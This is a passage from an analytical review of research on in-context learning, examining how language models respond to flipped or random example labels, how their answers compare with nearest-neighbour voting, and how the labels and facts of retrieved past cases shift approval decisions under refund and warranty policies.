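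Krishna Kumar's paper scores each answer in three ways:

truth alignment = share of answers that match the true label

prior alignment = share of answers that match the model's own answer without examples

prompt alignment = share of answers that match the label implied by the examples

Truth alignment is ordinary accuracy. With flipped examples on a two-label task, prompt alignment is 100% minus accuracy. Both are sensible measures and much more informative than the paper's headline figure, the semantic override rate, which is zero by definition.

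On those measures, some of the small models did follow the flip. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no instruction training, scored 91.9% on film reviews with eight correct examples and 37.4% with eight flipped ones. Its prompt alignment was therefore 62.6%, and by Wei and colleagues' standard it had begun to override its prior. Accuracy dropped below 50% in five of the sixteen combinations of the paper's eight models and two sentiment datasets. Guessing could explain some of those results, which were close to 50%, but not the 37.4%.

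The number of examples probably made a large difference. With four flipped examples, the same Llama model still got 66.4% of reviews right, 29 points more than with eight. The effect showed no sign of levelling off at eight, where Krishna Kumar stopped, and Wei and colleagues used 32, so these results are a poor basis for saying that few-shot prompts can never reverse a label.

Instruction training seems to have made Llama-3.1-8B rely more on its prior, as Wei and colleagues also found with PaLM. On four of the five two-label tasks, the base version lost more accuracy than the instruction-trained version when the labels were flipped. The difference was largest in hate-speech detection, where the base version lost about 41 points and the instruction-trained version lost 13.

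Results on tasks with more labels give more support to Krishna Kumar's pessimism. On a four-label news task, the experiment moved every label one step round a cycle, so business stories, for example, carried the technology label. Accuracy for the instruction-trained Llama fell from 85.6% to 43.9%, but the examples hadn't taught it the new labelling rule. Only 20.8% of its answers matched the shifted label, fewer than the 25% expected from guessing, and about 35% matched neither the original label nor the shifted one.

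Krishna Kumar also argues that examples refine a model's prior rather than replace it, partly because prior alignment stayed high with correct examples, reaching 89.8% on one set of film reviews. But two accurate sets of answers must agree most of the time. The model was right on 90.4% of the reviews without examples and 92.5% with them. Even if its mistakes in the two runs were independent, the runs would agree on about 84% of the reviews (0.904 × 0.925 + 0.096 × 0.075).

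On a task about duplicate questions, where the prior was weak, the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. The model was right 40.6% of the time without examples and 78.4% with correct ones. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, they would agree on about 45% of the questions, but they agreed on only 34.9%. Only about a third of the answers the model got right with correct examples matched its answers without examples, so the examples mostly replaced the prior. Flipped examples also helped, raising accuracy to 71.6%. The model must have been learning something from them other than the rule in their labels, most likely what the task was.

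### When a gain counts as learning

Wang, Tse and Zhu used between 4 and 32 examples and kept the ordinary label words, as Krishna Kumar did, so the choice of words doesn't explain the difference. On tasks such as sentiment and hate speech, they mapped each correct answer to one fixed incorrect option, both in the examples and in the answer key. All seven models scored higher against the altered key with examples than without.

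Gains from flipped examples can be misleading because a model that answers from a good prior starts with a very low score against the flipped key. If it gets 90% of queries right by the original key, it gets 10% right by the flipped key. Flipped examples that merely confused it into guessing would raise that score to 50%, a gain of 40 points, even though it hadn't learned the new rule. The paper's results are consistent with this. The two models that gained almost nothing from correct examples, Mamba2 and Zamba2, did gain from flipped ones, where a lower starting score would leave more room to improve.

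Krishna Kumar's film-review results show how much the choice of measure matters. In the following table, each score against the flipped labels is 100 minus the published accuracy. The gain is the measure that Wang, Tse and Zhu use.

| Model | No examples, score against flipped labels | Eight flipped examples, same scoring | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.5% | 62.6% | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | 9.6% | 52.6% | 43.0 |
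| Gemma-3-12B | 10.4% | 37.0% | 26.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.9% | 18.4% | 12.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 51.1% | 33.1% | −18.0 |

Gemma-3-4B learned the flip if any increase in flipped answers counts, although it still gave the ordinary answer more than 80% of the time. Only the base Llama model clearly gave the flipped answer more than 50% of the time. The smallest Gemma model, by contrast, was guessing without examples, and a single flipped example raised its accuracy against the true labels to 84.0%, higher than a single correct example did. With more flipped examples, its accuracy fell to 66.9%. It looks as though the first example showed the model what the task was, and later ones gradually shifted it towards the reversed labels.

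The four main flip studies therefore used four different tests of success:

| Study | Parameters | Examples in a two-label prompt | What counts as following the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Up to 540 billion | 32 | Accuracy against the true labels falls below 50% |
| Kossen and colleagues | 7 to 70 billion | As many as fit | The model becomes as certain as with the original labels |
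| Krishna Kumar | 1 to 12 billion | 1 to 8 | An answer matches both the true and the flipped label |
| Wang, Tse and Zhu | 1 to 1.5 billion | 4 to 32 | The score against flipped labels rises above the score without examples |

No two-label answer can meet Krishna Kumar's condition, and almost any disturbance of a strong prior meets the one set by Wang, Tse and Zhu. Wei and colleagues' test is the most useful of the four for deciding whether a model's answers reversed, if the two labels are about equally common and the result is far enough below 50% to rule out guessing.

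Wang, Tse and Zhu also repeated the random-label experiment on 16 datasets that Min and colleagues had used. This time the share of correct labels mattered a good deal. Adding examples made the models worse when none or a quarter of the labels were correct, but improved most of them when three quarters were correct. These models were smaller than four of the six that Min and colleagues tested, so model size can't fully explain the earlier result. More recent training methods and data may have made small models more sensitive to labels, but nobody has isolated that cause.

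### Examples that contradict a prior and are right

Flipped labels contradict both the model's prior and the truth. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* tests examples that contradict only the prior. In one case, a model given no examples says that a peacock pictured with three legs has two. The researchers added 16 correctly labelled examples, mixing ordinary and altered pictures and balancing the labels so that repeating a common answer would not help.

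In the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the examples raised accuracy by 27.2 points on altered pictures but only 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the altered pictures. Shuffling the labels also had little effect on these small versions. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern, but here following the examples means giving the right answer, so a tendency to avoid false statements can't explain the small models' weaker response.

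Examples helped less when the models lacked the underlying skill. The researchers asked models to count between 8 and 16 plain shapes, a task with no misleading prior. Examples helped for some counts and hurt for others, including 10 and 15. The researchers suggest that examples can direct a model to an ability it already has but can't reliably supply a missing one. If so, reversing two sentiment labels may be an unusually easy case, because a model that can already tell praise from complaint only has to swap two words. Cycling four news labels is harder, and following an unfamiliar rule for approving refunds may be harder still.

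### How long the results may last

Wei and colleagues tested models from 2022 or earlier, and the two flip studies of 2025 tested models with at most 12 billion parameters. None of these studies tested a frontier model of 2026. DeepSeek-R1 is newer and much stronger than most of these models, and it scored 6% on reviews when every example label was wrong. This suggests that capable models still follow a complete flip, at least when the prompt contains no instructions.

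In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested whether 50 widely cited findings about language models still hold. They reran the findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to each effect. They counted a finding as expired if its fitted effect in September 2026 was at most a fifth of its original size. Of the 50 findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

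Queen and Zou's typical examples of expired and weakened findings concern things such as counting letters, inventing citations and resisting jailbreaks, not corrupted labels, so the 44% is only a rough base rate for this literature. Their breakdown is more helpful, because most of the expired findings are failures that newer models no longer make. "Small models cannot follow flipped labels" is a claim of that kind, and the results for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B already count against it. The claim that random labels barely matter also looks doubtful, because the 1-billion-parameter models of 2025 reacted strongly to the share of correct labels.

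Kossen and colleagues found that priors keep some influence, which could shrink or grow in stronger models. A stronger model may learn a reversed rule more fully, or its training may make it rely more on what it already knows, as Flan-PaLM's did. The difference between random and flipped labels should remain whatever the model, because it comes from how experimenters construct the labels. On a two-label task, sixteen random labels support the right rule and its reverse equally on average.

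## What changes when the examples are chosen for their similarity to the query?

When a search program picks examples similar to the query, a model can often answer correctly by copying their labels, without reasoning, because similar cases usually share a label.

Choosing similar examples changes what a label flip measures. With random examples and two equally common labels, a copied label is right about half the time both before and after the flip. Now suppose a model copies on half of its queries and answers the rest from its prior, and retrieval is good enough that the copied label is right 85% of the time. After the flip, the copied label is right only 15% of the time, so the model's overall accuracy falls by 35 points, even though it works the same way as it would with random examples. A larger drop with retrieved examples therefore doesn't show that the model learned more from them.

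How well copying labels works depends on how the examples are retrieved. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 three retrieved examples for each film review it had to classify. They compared it with a nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN), which answers with the most common label among the most similar examples. When the search used general-purpose embeddings, kNN was right 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing, while GPT-3 was right 92.0% of the time. With embeddings from a network trained on sentiment, kNN rose to 92.5% and GPT-3 to 93.4%.

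GPT-3 can't have reached 92.0% by copying the most common label, because that label didn't help predict the answer. In the other test, copying could account for almost all of its accuracy. But GPT-3's score barely changed between the two tests, so there is little reason to think it switched to copying. A model can match kNN's accuracy without copying, simply because both are good at the task.

### Answers that follow the nearest labels

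Lyu and colleagues noticed in 2022 that correct labels matter more when the examples are similar to the query. With randomly chosen examples, GPT-J did about as well with random labels as with correct ones on three sets of reviews. With the most similar examples, random labels hurt its performance much more.

In one illustration, the query is a review of a player that "may be" cool but isn't worth its price, and one of the three examples makes the same complaint. The model answered "great" when that example was labeled "great" and "terrible" when it was labeled "terrible". But changing that label also changed which label was most common among the three, so the model could have been copying either the similar example's label or the most common one.

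In another, more informative experiment, they took sentences from a large text collection, gave them random labels and used them as examples. On three datasets from subject areas outside the collection, GPT-J's accuracy averaged 62.9% with randomly chosen sentences and 56.3% with the sentences most similar to the query. The labels were random in both conditions, so the model probably followed them more when the sentences were similar. The gap was smaller on six other datasets, and smaller or absent when GPT-J chose its answers by the direct method. Accuracy on the three datasets rose to 67.7% when they used the sentence next to each similar one and replaced the label words with synonyms, which the model could not simply repeat as its answer.

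Milios and colleagues tested whether the labels of retrieved examples are enough to explain a model's accuracy. In their "resampled" condition, they kept those labels but replaced the examples with others from the same categories, chosen without regard to similarity. A model that copied the most common label would be just as accurate in this condition. On HWU64, a set of user requests with 64 categories, both OPT 175B and LLaMA 7B lost accuracy, so they were using more than the label counts. They might have been copying the label of the example most similar to the query, or comparing the query with the examples.

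Resampling made almost no difference on GoEmotions, where the task is to name the emotion in a comment. Similarity was a poor guide there. A program that copied the nearest label had an F1 score of about 11 out of 100, compared with about 38 for the best model. (F1 combines how many of a category's cases a system finds with how often it is right when it names that category.)

On the user requests, shuffling the labels hurt performance more than resampling the examples or using arbitrary labels. The drop grew with the number of examples in the prompt, and it was greater for larger models, as in Wei and Zhou's flip experiments. Even so, the models performed well above chance, which suggests that the category names still helped them.

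Correctly labeled examples can also mislead a model. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, gave four models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, five examples per query on nine classification datasets. In two of the conditions, every example was correctly labeled but came from a different category than the query, so none of the labels was the right answer. The models did worse when these examples were the most similar ones available than when they were random. Most of the tasks had only two labels, so all five examples had the same wrong label in both conditions. A model that copied the most common label would have done equally badly in each, so the difference must come from the examples' similarity to the query.

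Long and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps because it finds examples with the right label, which the model then follows. Similar examples from the query's own category helped Mistral and Llama 2 more than ordinary retrieval did, but when all the examples had the same label, the models also gave answers outside the permitted set more often. The results with examples from the wrong categories are weaker evidence of label copying than they seem, because a model that compared cases carefully would also struggle if it never saw an example from the right category.

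A model may do some of this searching itself. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reports that very long prompts help mainly because they contain more examples relevant to the query, rather than because the model learns a better boundary between categories. If so, a flip test with many random examples has the same problem as one with a few retrieved examples.

### How far a simple vote gets

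Political scientists often classify texts with a codebook, a document that defines each category. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested whether language models that do this work follow the definitions, the names of the categories or the labels of past examples. They used three datasets that people had already labelled:

- CCC consists of news reports about protests in the United States, and five categories occur in it.
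- BFRS consists of short reports of political violence in Pakistan, in 12 categories.
- Manifesto consists of single sentences from party platforms, in 49 categories.

The two main models were Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, open models that were well behind the frontier by the time of the study. For each text, an embedding search found the most similar labelled examples (10 for CCC, 20 for BFRS and 8 for Manifesto). The kNN program used the same examples and answered with their most common label, breaking ties by total similarity.

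The next table gives weighted F1 on the test texts. Weighted F1 averages the categories' F1 scores, giving common categories more weight, and ranges from 0 to 1.

| | Manifesto | CCC | BFRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, codebook only | 0.404 | 0.658 | 0.548 |
| Mistral, codebook and retrieved examples | 0.551 | 0.677 | 0.774 |
| Llama, codebook only | 0.485 | 0.652 | 0.704 |
| Llama, codebook and retrieved examples | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.806 |
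| kNN, same retrieved examples | 0.515 | 0.649 | 0.760 |

Retrieved examples helped both models a good deal on Manifesto and BFRS. To see how much of that gain a simple vote could supply, Mishra and colleagues calculated:

share recovered = (kNN − codebook only) / (codebook and examples − codebook only)

For Mistral on Manifesto, this is (0.515 − 0.404) / (0.551 − 0.404), or about 75%. On BFRS it is about 93%. On the development texts, which the researchers used to choose the number of examples, the figures are 74% and 88%. The paper's headline range of 74–93% comes from these four results.

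All four come from Mistral. The same calculation with Llama's published test scores gives only about 35% on Manifesto and 55% on BFRS, because Llama did better than Mistral with the codebook alone and ended up further ahead of kNN. So the headline figure doesn't hold for language models in general. On CCC, kNN did slightly worse than Mistral with the codebook alone, so it recovered none of the gain. The researchers left CCC out because the gain there was too small to give a stable ratio.

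The share recovered also compares only totals. It doesn't show that Mistral improved on the same texts that kNN got right.

Other comparisons suggest that the examples worked mainly as local evidence about the query. On Manifesto, Mistral scored 0.396 with random examples, slightly less than with none. It scored 0.513 with 98 examples, two from each category, but 0.551 with only the eight most similar to the query. If Mistral had been learning what each category meant from the examples, covering every category should have helped more than it did. But the eight nearest examples were both more relevant and more concentrated on a few labels, and the experiment can't separate these two advantages. Near-copies of the query don't explain the result, since removing the most similar examples hardly changed the scores.

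The models' advantage over kNN was small, at most 0.056 on the test texts, and it depended on whether the retrieved labels agreed. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on development texts for Mistral, Llama and kNN, in that order.

| Retrieved labels | Manifesto | CCC | BFRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 83.1 / 89.2 / 93.8 | 79.4 / 79.4 / 79.4 | 96.9 / 96.9 / 97.7 |
| Four or more different labels | 48.5 / 50.7 / 41.9 | 71.2 / 69.5 / 61.0 | 66.8 / 71.4 / 61.9 |
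| Two leading labels closest to a tie | 47.6 / 49.2 / 28.9 | 66.7 / 59.5 / 52.4 | 58.4 / 63.4 / 49.3 |

When every example had the same label, the models did no better than kNN. On Manifesto they did worse, because they sometimes departed from a shared label that was nearly always right. These departures show that the models did not only copy labels. When the examples had different labels, both models beat kNN on all three datasets, by up to 20 points.

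Those 20 points may not reflect reasoning. kNN is bound to do badly when its two leading labels are nearly tied, and almost any further information would improve on it. The models also had the codebook and their prior, so they could have broken the tie without comparing the cases.

Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vote*, found a similar pattern in tables of data, such as loan applications and medical measurements. They gave four models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families the same eight neighbours used by a version of kNN that gives closer neighbours more weight. Averaged over 19 datasets, kNN was right 85.5% of the time and the best model 85.3%. When the neighbours split four against four, three of the models beat kNN, the best by 3.6 points. When five, six or seven of the eight agreed, all four models did worse than kNN, and when all eight agreed, the models and kNN did almost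 equally well.

Neither study let the models write out any reasoning, so both measure what models do when they have to answer at once.

### When definitions and example labels disagree

The codebook, the category names and the example labels normally all indicate the same answer. Mishra and colleagues made them conflict to see which one a model follows.

The first test used no examples. It paired each definition with a different category name, so the definition of a march might appear under the name RALLY. A model that followed the definitions would then answer RALLY for a march. Across ten such rearrangements, Mistral followed the definitions in an average of 10.8% of its answers on CCC and kept to the original names in 55.8%. On Manifesto, the figures were 3.2% and 30.3%. On BFRS, they were 12.9% and 20.9%, and most answers matched neither. Further training on human-labelled texts raised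 accuracy with the normal codebook, but it mostly made the models more likely to keep to the original names and did not reliably make them follow rearranged definitions.

The researchers then added retrieved examples and changed the definitions and the example labels independently. In each dataset they swapped one pair of categories: protest and rally in CCC, assassination and terrorism in BFRS, and support for welfare and support for environmentalism in Manifesto. They kept the retrieved texts and their order the same. The scores below are weighted F1 on the test texts, in the order Manifesto, CCC, BFRS.

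| Definitions | Example labels | Scored against | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original labels | 0.551 / 0.677 / 0.774 | 0.570 / 0.639 / 0.806 |
| Original | Swapped | Original labels | 0.466 / 0.515 / 0.455 | 0.543 / 0.566 / 0.430 |
| None | Swapped | Original labels | 0.439 / 0.488 / 0.407 | 0.538 / 0.594 / 0.402 |
| Swapped | Original | Swapped labels | 0.415 / 0.221 / 0.370 | 0.433 / 0.279 / 0.392 |
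| Swapped | Swapped | Swapped labels | 0.529 / 0.567 / 0.739 | 0.563 / 0.597 / 0.793 |

The scores for Manifesto change less than the others, largely because the swap affects fewer texts. About 18% of its development texts have one of the two swapped labels, compared with 51% in BFRS and 87% in CCC.

The last two rows give the clearest comparison, because only the example labels differ between them. Changing those labels to match the swapped definitions raised F1 by between 0.114 and 0.401. The largest gain was for Llama on BFRS. With swapped definitions and no examples, Llama scored 0.562 against the swapped labels. Adding examples with their original labels lowered its score to 0.392, and relabelling the same examples raised it to 0.793.

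Written definitions still had some influence. Mishra and colleagues took the texts that a model had assigned to one of the two swapped categories and counted how many answers moved to the other after the example labels were swapped. With swapped examples alone, 71% of Llama's answers moved on Manifesto, 69% on CCC and 89% on BFRS. When the prompt also included the original codebook, the figures were 9%, 20% and 79%. So the codebook almost cancelled the effect of the swapped labels on Manifesto but reduced it only slightly on BFRS. Mistral followed the swapped labels less often than Llama when it had only the examples, but adding the codebook also made less difference, and 26%, 44% and 65% of its answers still moved. The prompt without the codebook also lacked the list of permitted labels, so the definitions weren't the only difference between the two prompts.

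On CCC, the codebook's definitions somewhat reduced the harm from swapped examples. Swapping lowered Llama's score by 0.095 without the codebook (from 0.689 to 0.594) and by 0.073 with it (from 0.639 to 0.566). The table still shows a lower score on swapped examples with the codebook than without it, because the codebook also lowered Llama's score when nothing was swapped.

The category names also matter. When the definitions were swapped but the examples were not, replacing the names with neutral identifiers raised Mistral's score on CCC from 0.221 to 0.480 and Llama's from 0.279 to 0.454. Much of the models' failure to follow the swapped definitions on CCC therefore seems to have come from the ordinary meanings of words like "protest". On BFRS, neutral names raised the score by only about 0.03, so the example labels probably mattered more than the names.

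The example labels had the most consistent effect on the answer, but no single source determined it in every case. The definitions had far more effect when the examples supported them than when the examples contradicted them.

Mistral's scores in the last row of the table (0.529, 0.567 and 0.739) could come largely from copying the example labels, so they don't show that consistent examples teach a model to follow new definitions. kNN, which reads no definitions, would still score 0.515, 0.649 and 0.760 after the swap, because consistently relabelling the examples relabels its answers in the same way. But copying alone would not have lowered Mistral's score on CCC from 0.677 to 0.567. Something else, most likely the familiar names, must have shifted some answers back towards the original labels.

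The same problem arises when every category gets a new label. When only the definitions changed, Mistral's average score was between 0.021 and 0.025 on the three datasets. When the examples changed too, it was between 0.485 and 0.704. kNN still scored higher on each dataset, although Mistral's increase looks like a large improvement in following the codebook. Mishra and colleagues note that their tests show which mapping a model's answers agree with, but not what inside the model caused the agreement.

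### Does matching kNN prove copying?

A model and kNN can have the same accuracy but give different answers, so researchers have to compare their answers query by query to tell whether the model behaves like kNN.

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, did this for three models on six datasets. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

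Chance agreement is the agreement expected from how often each method gives each label. Kappa is 1 if the methods' answers are identical and about 0 if they agree no more often than chance.

One task was to tell human writing from machine-generated text. With 20 retrieved examples, kNN and GPT-4o-mini were both right 58% of the time, but the kappa between their answers was −0.02. The model clearly wasn't copying the most common label among the examples, although the accuracy figures alone might have suggested it was. On news topics, with 10 examples, kNN scored 88% and GPT-4o-mini 89%, and they gave mostly the same answers, with a kappa of 0.87.

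High agreement is harder to interpret than low agreement because two methods that are both usually right will mostly agree anyway. The same problem affects Krishna Kumar's figures for prior alignment. If kNN and GPT-4o-mini made independent mistakes on the news stories, with the four topics equally common and wrong answers spread evenly, they would still agree on about 79% of the stories, which gives a kappa of 0.72. The observed kappa of 0.87 corresponds to agreement on about 90%. Only the extra 11 points or so need explaining, and they are much less striking than a kappa of 0.87 on its own.

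This also weakens Narnoli and Surdeanu's main conclusion that models behave like kNN when the retrieved examples are relevant. Kappa tended to be higher on datasets with more relevant examples, but relevant examples also make kNN more accurate, which by itself raises kappa when the model is accurate too. Six datasets are also too few for a reliable correlation. Their practical advice may still be sound, since someone who needs only the labels can use kNN and save the cost of a language model, whatever the model does internally.

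The queries that kNN gets wrong are more informative. On a set of loan applications, Wang and colleagues found that kNN and Gemma3-12B were each right 73.6% of the time. The model corrected kNN on 4.8% of the applications and was wrong where kNN was right on another 4.8%. Both were wrong on 21.6%, and because there were only two labels, they gave the same wrong answer each time. The model therefore repeated about 82% of kNN's mistakes (21.6 of the 26.4 percentage points). If its mistakes had been unrelated to kNN's, it would have repeated about 26% of them.

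The same model behaved differently on a diabetes dataset, where it disagreed with kNN on about a third of the cases and was wrong in roughly two thirds of those disagreements. How closely a model follows its neighbours' labels can therefore vary a lot between tasks, so a result from one dataset is weak evidence of how the model will behave on another.

The comparison also depends on which copying program the researchers choose. In a prompt that Mishra and colleagues print, the query is a sentence about everyone benefiting as the economy improves, which human coders had labelled "market regulation". Mistral's output was "economic growth", the label of the most similar of the eight examples. Under the study's rule, kNN would have output "equality", one of two labels that appeared twice. Both answers are wrong, so they affect accuracy equally, but comparing Mistral with kNN would show a disagreement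 and miss a possible case of copying. Mistral's answer might equally be due to the sentence's mention of the economy.

A language model can make the same mistake as kNN without copying labels. Suppose an applicant with little income and a record of missed payments takes out a loan and repays it in full. The most similar past applicants mostly defaulted, so kNN predicts a default. A language model that ignored their labels and reasoned only from the applicant's finances would probably predict a default too.

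## Do the facts of a retrieved case and its label act in the same way?

For their study of approval decisions, Yao and colleagues wrote a request in which a customer asks the online games shop Steam to refund a co-operative game because an update removed the online mode that the shop had advertised. The customer bought the game 9 days earlier and has played it for 3 hours. The policy guarantees refunds only within 14 days of purchase and under 2 hours of play, and leaves other requests to a reviewer's discretion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided the request six times alongside three past cases marked DENY and never approved it. When the researchers changed the three marks to APPROVE, the model approved the request all six times.

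The three past cases were near-copies of the request, each with a serious flaw. In one, the customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, which another rule excludes. In another, the customer had been banned from the game for cheating. In the third, the purchase was 200 days old and the customer had played for 120 hours. All three should have been labeled DENY, so the approvals followed three records with the wrong verdict.

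Flipping the labels of the past cases had a large effect. Yao and colleagues also varied the facts of those cases, and on average the facts had the opposite effect from the labels. Past cases that deserved approval on their facts made the model less likely to approve the new request.

### Changing labels and facts separately

The team wrote 310 requests under paraphrases of nine real policies, including Airbnb refunds, Apple's warranty and relief from US tax penalties. DeepSeek decided each request four times without past cases, and the team kept the 65 that it approved one to three times. For each of these borderline requests, they wrote six near-copies, changing one to five details. By their reading of the rules, three of the six deserved approval (the approve-side cases) and three deserved denial (the deny-side cases). The approve-side copies of the Steam request, for example, change only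 the playing time, to between 40 minutes and an hour and a half.

Each prompt contained the rules, the request and either the three approve-side cases or the three deny-side cases. All three cases had the label APPROVE, all three had the label DENY, or none had a label. The request, the rules and the instructions stayed the same throughout.

The design gives two measures. If A(facts, label) is the share of decisions that approve the request, then:

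label effect = ½ × [A(approve-side, APPROVE) − A(approve-side, DENY) + A(deny-side, APPROVE) − A(deny-side, DENY)]

facts contrast = A(approve-side, no label) − A(deny-side, no label)

The next table gives DeepSeek's approval rates, each based on 390 decisions (65 requests, six tries each). Without past cases, the rate was 55.1%.

| Past cases shown | Labelled APPROVE | Without labels | Labelled DENY |
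|---|---|---|---|
| Three approve-side cases | 44.1% | 33.1% | 5.6% |
| Three deny-side cases | 73.6% | 59.2% | 28.7% |

Switching the labels from DENY to APPROVE raised approvals by 38.5 points with approve-side facts and by 44.9 points with deny-side facts. The label effect is the average of the two, 41.7 points (95% interval 31.3 to 52.0). The facts contrast is −26.2 points (interval −40.0 to −12.8). The label effect was positive and the facts contrast negative under all nine policies.

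OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern on the same requests, with a label effect of 32.7 points and a facts contrast of −21.0. On 34 requests under invented policies, the label effect was 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

Labels also affected Luna's decisions on requests it had decided consistently without past cases. The researchers had chosen 65 requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, but without past cases Luna decided 45 of them the same way in all six tries. Switching the labels still moved its approval rate on those 45 by 27.2 percentage points.

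### Wrong records have more influence than right ones

In a store without errors, approve-side cases are labeled APPROVE and deny-side cases are labeled DENY. The approval rates in those two conditions are 44.1% and 28.7%. The gap is only 15.4 points because the facts offset much of the labels' effect. Someone who compared a working system's decisions with retrieved approvals and with retrieved denials might therefore wrongly conclude that past verdicts matter little.

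When the labels are wrong, the effects of the facts and the label add together. The approval rate was 73.6% with deny-side cases labeled APPROVE and 5.6% with approve-side cases labeled DENY, a gap of 68 points. Wrongly labeled cases can therefore shift decisions much more than correctly labeled ones.

Adding past cases correctly recorded as approved even lowered the approval rate, from 55.1% without past cases to 44.1%. A company that added good examples of approved claims to make its system more generous could find that it approves fewer claims.

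### Why approvable cases lower approvals

Most of the difference in approvals between approve-side and deny-side facts came from the approve-side cases. In a later run, Yao and colleagues compared both kinds of case, without labels, with a lookup that returned no past cases. The approve-side cases lowered approvals by 22.3 points, while the deny-side cases raised them by 6.7 points, which could be chance.

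One explanation is that the model uses the past cases to work out what the request lacks, which the researchers call discriminative inference. A customer who played for 3 hours stands out as over the limit when compared with three customers who played for less than 2 hours. Whether this comparison is sound depends on the rules. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which tests models on legal precedents, counts a difference between two cases as significant only if one lawyer could emphasise it and the opposing lawyer could not play it down. The extra playing time may fail that test, because the policy allows discretionary refunds above the limit.

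The other explanation is a contrast bias, in which strong cases make the next case look weaker even if they reveal nothing relevant about it. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found an effect in this direction when models graded search results in batches. The researchers placed the same moderately relevant passages after highly relevant or irrelevant ones. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave them lower grades after the highly relevant ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did so only in the shortest batches, and in the longest it tended to give them higher grades. These results also fit both explanations, because an excellent passage shows what a merely good one is missing.

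Yao and colleagues used human judgments to test whether the approve-side cases help the model identify requests it should deny. Three annotators used the written policies to judge 40 of the 65 requests, and agreed on final answers of APPROVE for 19, DENY for 20 and "insufficient information" for one. If the facts contrast reflected such a correction, it should appear mainly among the requests the annotators denied, but it was −23.3 points among those and −24.6 among the ones they approved.

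So the facts of past cases can move a model away from the answer that people would give. The comparison doesn't establish that the effect is equally strong in both groups, because the difference of 1.2 points has an interval of roughly 25 points either way. It also doesn't identify the cause, because a model with a contrast bias would produce the same result as one that counts every missing feature against a request, whether or not the rules make that feature decisive.

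A better test would use approvable past cases that include no details missing from the request. Such cases should have no effect if the model is making a discriminative inference, but should lower the approval rate if it has a contrast bias.

### Cases borrowed from another request

To find out whether the effects depend on near-copies, Yao and colleagues ran a new experiment that showed DeepSeek both each request's own near-copies and, separately, those of another request under the same policy:

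| | Request's own near-copies | Another request's near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Label effect | 42.7 | 9.0 |
| Facts contrast | −29.0 | −22.3 |

Borrowing the cases removed about four fifths of the label effect but less than a quarter of the facts contrast, and that smaller reduction could be due to chance.

The borrowed cases are a useful control for label copying because they carried the same three labels in the same positions. A model that repeated the most common or the latest label would have responded just as strongly to them, so the drop from 42.7 to 9.0 points rules out such repetition as the main explanation. The drop fits a model that copies labels from cases resembling the request, but it also fits one that compares cases and reasonably gives more weight to a verdict on nearly identical facts. The borrowed cases often involved different rules too, so similarity may not be the only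 thing that changed.

The size of the drop probably depends on which cases the experimenter substitutes. For the invented policies, the substitutes were clear-cut cases of the same policy, and the label effect was still 15 to 23 points.

The borrowed cases do not settle which of the two explanations of the facts contrast is right. They might have done so if they had shown nothing that the request lacked, but for 61 of the 65 requests, at least one borrowed approve-side case relied on a rule that the request's own approve-side cases also used. The remaining four requests are too few to decide between the explanations.

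### Clear requests, arithmetic and thinking

The researchers also tested 72 requests that had not passed their selection, mostly ones that DeepSeek had always approved or always denied. The label effect was 4.0 points on these and 11.5 on the borderline ones. But the 72 requests all came with borrowed cases, whose labels have little effect even on borderline requests, so the result doesn't show that clear requests are unaffected by a wrong label on a near-copy.

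Another test used 24 requests that could be decided with one step of arithmetic, such as counting days against a 14-day limit. The three past cases always had the same correct answer as the request, so a model that only copied labels would score 100% with correct labels and 0% with flipped ones. DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without past cases, 93.8% with correct labels and 81.2% with flipped labels. Accuracy was 12.5 points lower with flipped labels than with correct ones (before rounding), but the interval for this difference runs from −1.5 to 31.9, so the effect of the labels here is uncertain.

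Taken at face value, the figures suggest that the model copied some labels, and that the past cases may also have helped in a way that didn't depend on their labels, perhaps by showing which calculation to make. If the model had copied the label on 12.5% of its decisions and made the rest as it did without past cases, it would have scored 82.4% with correct labels and 69.9% with flipped ones. It scored about 11 points higher than that in both conditions.

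Letting DeepSeek think before it answered reduced the label effect on the invented policies from 55.1 to 37.5 points. Thinking also lowered its approval rate when it saw no past cases, from 54.4% to 25.0%. Many of the requests may therefore no longer have been close calls, which could explain part of the reduction in the label effect.

### "Copies or reasons" is not one choice

DeepSeek and Luna showed both a label effect and a facts contrast. They followed the labels closely enough to reverse many decisions, but they also responded to the facts of the cases. A model that only copied labels would show a label effect but no facts contrast, because unlabelled cases give it nothing to copy. A model that answered only from its prior would show neither.

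A label flip keeps the content of the examples fixed, so it can't measure how much that content matters. A model that shows a large label effect may therefore still have used the content. But a response to content may be a mistake rather than reasoning, as a contrast bias would be. To learn how a model uses past cases, an experimenter has to measure the effects of content and labels separately, then check whether the rules justify each one.

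### Earlier verdicts without retrieval

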